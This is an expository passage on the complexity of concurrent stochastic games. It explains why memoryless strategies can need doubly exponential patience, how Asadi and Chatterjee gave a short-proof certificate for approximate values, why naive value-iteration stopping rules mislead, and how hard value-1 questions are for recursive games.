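A flawed proof that approximating the value to a fixed error is in both NP and coNP appeared in 2004. The idea was to guess nearly optimal memoryless strategies for both players and check them, as in turn-based games. Etessami and Yannakakis pointed out in 2008 that the proof was wrong, and a year later Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen, Michal Koucký and Peter Bro Miltersen showed that such strategies can be too long to write down.

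Their example, in terms of the snowball game, is a row of $N$ games without ice. A runner who gets home in one game moves on to the next, and wins by getting home in the last. A runner who is hit in any game loses the whole row. If the runner hides and the thrower waits, play goes back to the first game. Let $p_j$ be the probability with which a memoryless runner runs in game $j$. Every $p_j$ has to be positive, because otherwise the runner would never get past game $j$ against a thrower who always waits.

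Now let the thrower throw in game $j$ and wait in all the others. Play reaches game $j$ sooner or later. There the runner loses with probability $p_j$, goes on to win the remaining games without a restart with probability $(1-p_j)\,p_{j+1}\cdots p_N$, and otherwise starts again. Overall, the runner loses with probability

$$\frac{p_j}{p_j+(1-p_j)\,p_{j+1}\cdots p_N}.$$

To keep this below ε, the runner needs $p_j$ to be at most about $\varepsilon\,p_{j+1}\cdots p_N$. Then $p_N$ is at most about ε, $p_{N-1}$ at most about $\varepsilon^2$, and the exponent keeps doubling with each earlier game. With seven games and ε = 0.01, the runner must run in the first game with a probability of at most about $10^{-128}$. With 50 games, this probability has more than a quadrillion zeros after the decimal point. The value of the game is 1 for every $N$.

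Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen call the inverse of the smallest positive probability in a strategy its patience. Doubly exponential patience is sometimes necessary, and later work showed that it is always sufficient for both players.

### A correct proof, 22 years later

Written out in full, $2^{-2^{50}}$ takes about a quadrillion binary digits, but in floating-point form it is short because only the exponent has to be written. In 2013, Søren Frederiksen and Miltersen used this form to guess nearly optimal strategies. Checking a guess was still hard because it requires finding the opponent's best reply, and their method uses a solver for NP problems to do that.

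In their main theorem, Asadi and Chatterjee remove that solver. They write numbers as sums of polynomially many signed powers of two, such as $2^{-1}-2^{-2^n}$, which would need about $2^n$ digits in floating-point form. Unlike floating-point numbers, these sums can be added, multiplied and compared exactly in polynomial time. As before, they replace the game with a discounted one whose discount factor is doubly exponentially close to 1. The proof they ask for contains a strategy for each player and, for each strategy, a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on what it achieves in every state.

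Fixing the strategy turns the Shapley operator into a one-player operator Ψ, and one application of Ψ is enough to check each bound. If $L\le\Psi(L)$, then $L$ is a valid lower bound, for the same reason that Hoffman and Karp's guarantees never decrease. Similarly, if $\Psi(U)\le U$, then $U$ is a valid upper bound.

The hard part is showing that short bounds of this kind exist. Rounding the true values doesn't work. If a state $s$ has reward 0 and leads only to $s'$, then $v(s)=\lambda v(s')$, which is smaller than $v(s')$ by a doubly exponentially small amount. Rounding both to thirty digits makes them equal, so the inequality $L(s)\le\lambda L(s')$ fails.

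Instead, Asadi and Chatterjee apply one function $f$ to all the values at once. Let $f$ be non-decreasing and convex with $f(x)\le x$. For every action that the proof has to consider, the value of a state is at most the one-step average of the rewards and the next values. Since $f$ is convex, $f$ of an average is at most the average of $f$, so $L=f(v)$ satisfies $L\le\Psi(L)$. To keep the outputs of $f$ short, they make $f$ linear between consecutive values and shrink the gap between each pair by a factor slightly below 1, chosen so that the new gap has only a few significant digits. The factors increase from left to right by enough that the rounding cannot break the convexity of $f$.

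So the 2004 claim is true after all, in a stronger form. The theorem covers the mean payoff as well as reachability, and the error can be as small as $2^{-B}$, where $B$ is part of the input. It shows that approximate values have short proofs, but it does not give a fast way to find them.

### Value iteration, by the numbers

Most solvers use value iteration in practice, and we can calculate how it performs on the row of snowball games. Suppose the current estimate for the next game is $y$ and the estimate for the first game is $x$. The matrix game has value $y^2/(2y-x)$, which exceeds $x$ by $g^2/(y+g)$, where $g=y-x$. So the gap is roughly squared with each game further back. If the estimate for the first game is $a$ below 1, one more round brings it closer by only about $a^{2^N}$.

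| Games in a row | Probability of running in the first game, to guarantee 0.99 | Rounds of value iteration to reach 0.99 | Answer if the solver stops when no number moves by more than a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.999 |
| 2 | about $10^{-4}$ | about 340,000 | 0.968 |
| 3 | about $10^{-8}$ | about $1.4\times10^{13}$ | 0.82 |
| 7 | about $10^{-128}$ | about $8\times10^{251}$ | 0.085 |

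The correct answer is 1 in every row. The last column uses the stopping rule that Grobelna and colleagues warn against. With seven games, it stops after roughly 8,000 rounds with an almost entirely wrong answer. Their own rule compares the lower bound with an upper bound, which here is 1 from the start. A solver that follows their rule never reports a false value, but with seven games it would never finish.

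Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen proved in 2011 that value iteration and strategy improvement can both need a doubly exponential number of iterations on concurrent reachability games.

Without simultaneous choices the delay is only singly exponential, but the stopping rule can be just as misleading. Suppose a game with no players reaches its target after 20 heads in a row and returns to the start after every tail. Its value is 1, but value iteration needs about 10 million rounds to reach 0.99. In round 20 the estimate at the start rises from 0 to $2^{-20}$, just under a millionth, and no other estimate changes. A solver with the same stopping rule halts there and reports a probability of about one in a million instead of 1.

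### Games with a call stack

The existential formula for reachability extends to single-exit termination games. It only needs the extra condition that the number at each call port is at least the product of the numbers at the called entry and the return port, and the minimiser's induction still works. Comparing the value with a threshold is therefore in PSPACE for these games too, as Etessami and Yannakakis showed.

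Finite and recursive games differ in how hard it is to decide whether the value is exactly 1. Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman showed in 1998 that this can be decided in polynomial time for finite concurrent reachability games, because the answer depends only on which moves are possible and not on their probabilities. With recursion, the problem is as hard as comparing the value of a finite game with a fraction.

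To see why, suppose a finite game has value $v$ and every play ends in a win or a loss. A procedure can play this game, return after a win, and call itself twice in a row after a loss. This is the earlier procedure with $v$ in place of the exit probability $p$, so its value is 1 if $v\ge\tfrac12$ and $v/(1-v)$ otherwise. For the house game, $v=\sqrt2-1$ and the procedure has value $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.707. For a threshold α other than 1/2, a biased coin toss at the start decides whether the players play the game. If α is below 1/2, they play it with probability $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, and otherwise the maximiser wins. If α is above 1/2, they play it with probability $1/(2\alpha)$, and otherwise the maximiser loses.

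Asadi and Chatterjee's games have the required form, so deciding whether a single-exit concurrent game has value 1 is PosSLP-hard. In the turn-based case, the same question is in NP and coNP, because each player has an optimal pure stackless strategy that can serve as a certificate. Fixing that strategy leaves a one-player game, so a polynomial-time algorithm can check it. The reduction goes only from finite games to recursive ones, so the polynomial-time algorithm for finite turn-based games does not give one for turn-based games with a call stack.
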